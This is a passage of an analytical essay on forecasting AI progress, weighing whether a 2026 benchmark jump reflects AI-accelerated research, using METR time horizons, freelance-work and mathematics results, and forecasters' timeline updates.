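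nostalgebraist, in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. Few people credited AI assistants for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's pace showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same one-time benefit a year later.

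This would explain why the speedup looks smaller when METR includes all developers. The industry's best score can rise at a steady pace while one company replaces another in the lead. Combined growth can also speed up without any company growing faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased.

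If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning training, its scores should keep rising at the new, faster rate and eventually slow as that training gets more expensive. If AI is now doing much of the research, they should rise faster and faster. One year of scores rising twice as fast as before fits both explanations.

Another check is whether researchers report enough help from AI to explain a doubled pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help that would take. Part of progress comes from growth in training compute, which hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of this figure, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because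 easy ideas run out sooner when research moves faster.

Anthropic's staff informally reported that internal models gave them about a twelvefold gain, compared with about fourfold from Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic assumed in April that doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold gain, in which case a twelvefold gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.6. Under Cotra's assumptions, the factor would be somewhat more than 2. The reports are therefore roughly consistent with METR's estimate, though staff may overstate the help they get.

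None of this evidence points to Mythos Preview as the cause, because the acceleration began about four months before Anthropic's staff had the model.

### How long are the tasks?

Task length might be a better check on the spring forecast because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's index. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task each model can complete, using over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent.

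METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The spring analysis put the model at 87 hours, more than five times that limit, so METR could not use its tasks to confirm or refute that estimate. As of August, METR had not published estimates for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Those estimates would have helped show whether the jump lasted.

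Time-horizon estimates are least reliable for long tasks. The suite METR (2026) expanded in January had 31 tasks at least eight hours long, but METR had measured human completion times for only five and estimated the rest. The confidence intervals remained very wide, and the trend changed somewhat depending on which tasks METR included. A model that finishes nearly all the tasks could have a time horizon of 20 hours or 200 hours.

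Doubling every month would be a 4,096-fold rise in a year, which is extreme compared with the older trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the expanded suite, put the recent rise at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. So if a faster pace ends, that doesn't necessarily mean it was an outlier.

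Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the 4.7-month doubling trend in AISI's series for security tasks. But they were released within weeks of each other, so they amount to one point in time, which isn't enough to distinguish a one-time jump from faster growth here either.

### Gains in paid work and mathematics

Later models have also improved well outside security. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

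An almost acceptable project earns no credit on the index, so small gains in reliability can produce a large rise, as they can with full exploits. If each project were a chain of 32 equally hard steps, the index would rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent when reliability per step rose from about 89 to 97 percent.

Progress in mathematics has been just as striking. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old algebra problem, for three or more dimensions. Tao (2026) remarks in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is very quick to verify but brute force would be unlikely to find it. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

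These results are strong evidence that AI became more capable in general over 2026, but weak evidence about why Mythos Preview jumped in April. Even if its lead in security came entirely from security exercises, Anthropic would still have spent the next seven months improving its models at other things, and Fable 5.2 would still probably be better than its predecessors at freelance work. Both the narrow and broad readings predict later progress, so that progress does little to favor either.

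Developers may also have trained later models for the new domains, especially mathematics, where a computer can check proofs. Anthropic could learn more about the original jump by running Mythos Preview itself on freelance projects and recent mathematical problems, with the same tools and budgets as newer models.

### The forecasts change in November

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, provides a useful record of how much each piece of evidence changed experienced forecasters' minds. The group shortened its timelines shortly before Mythos Preview came out. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI system good enough that a company with one would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

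Mythos Preview's jump had little visible effect on forecasts. In August, four months after the announcement, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

METR's report then changed the forecasts a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers than rely on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

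Their biggest reason was METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which is about the result of attributing 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI. In their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4 percent.

They checked the result with several methods.

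| Method | Predicted arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most depend on recent data from Anthropic. If those data overstate the speedup, several of the dates will be too early. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.24 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, but they think errors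 are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

The forecasters were right to respond more to METR's report than to Mythos Preview. A trend based on a year of models is better evidence of the future pace of progress than one model far above the trend line. But this trend comes from one company and the evidence for its cause is mostly secret, so a forecaster outside the company has good reason to change their forecast less than Lifland and colleagues did.

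### Forecasting after the next jump

After the next jump in one domain, a forecaster should forecast that domain and general AI capability separately. If the tests are sound, a model that is 7 months ahead in biology means that some biological abilities have arrived about 7 months early. With the illustrative variances used earlier, the model's expected general lead would be only 2 months, so the general forecast should move forward by about 2 months until results from other domains arrive.

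The forecaster can then assign a probability to each pattern. In the earlier example, suppose an outlier and a level shift each have a 40 percent chance and a doubled pace has a 20 percent chance. The average wait for the ability that had been 24 months away falls to about 19 months.

The next model of similar size and cost, tested with the same tools and budget, can change these probabilities quickly. Suppose it appears six months later, and its position relative to the old trend has a standard error of 3 points. If it is 11 points above the trend, the chance of a doubled pace rises from 20 percent to about 65 percent. If it is 6 points above, that chance falls to about 6 percent, and a level shift becomes by far the most likely explanation, at about 83 percent.

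But anyone who has to prepare for the new ability can't always wait for that model. If the pace really has doubled, the ability is only nine months away when the jump appears, and confirming the doubling would take six months, leaving three. Preparations that take longer than that would have to start while the chance that the pace had doubled was still only one in five.
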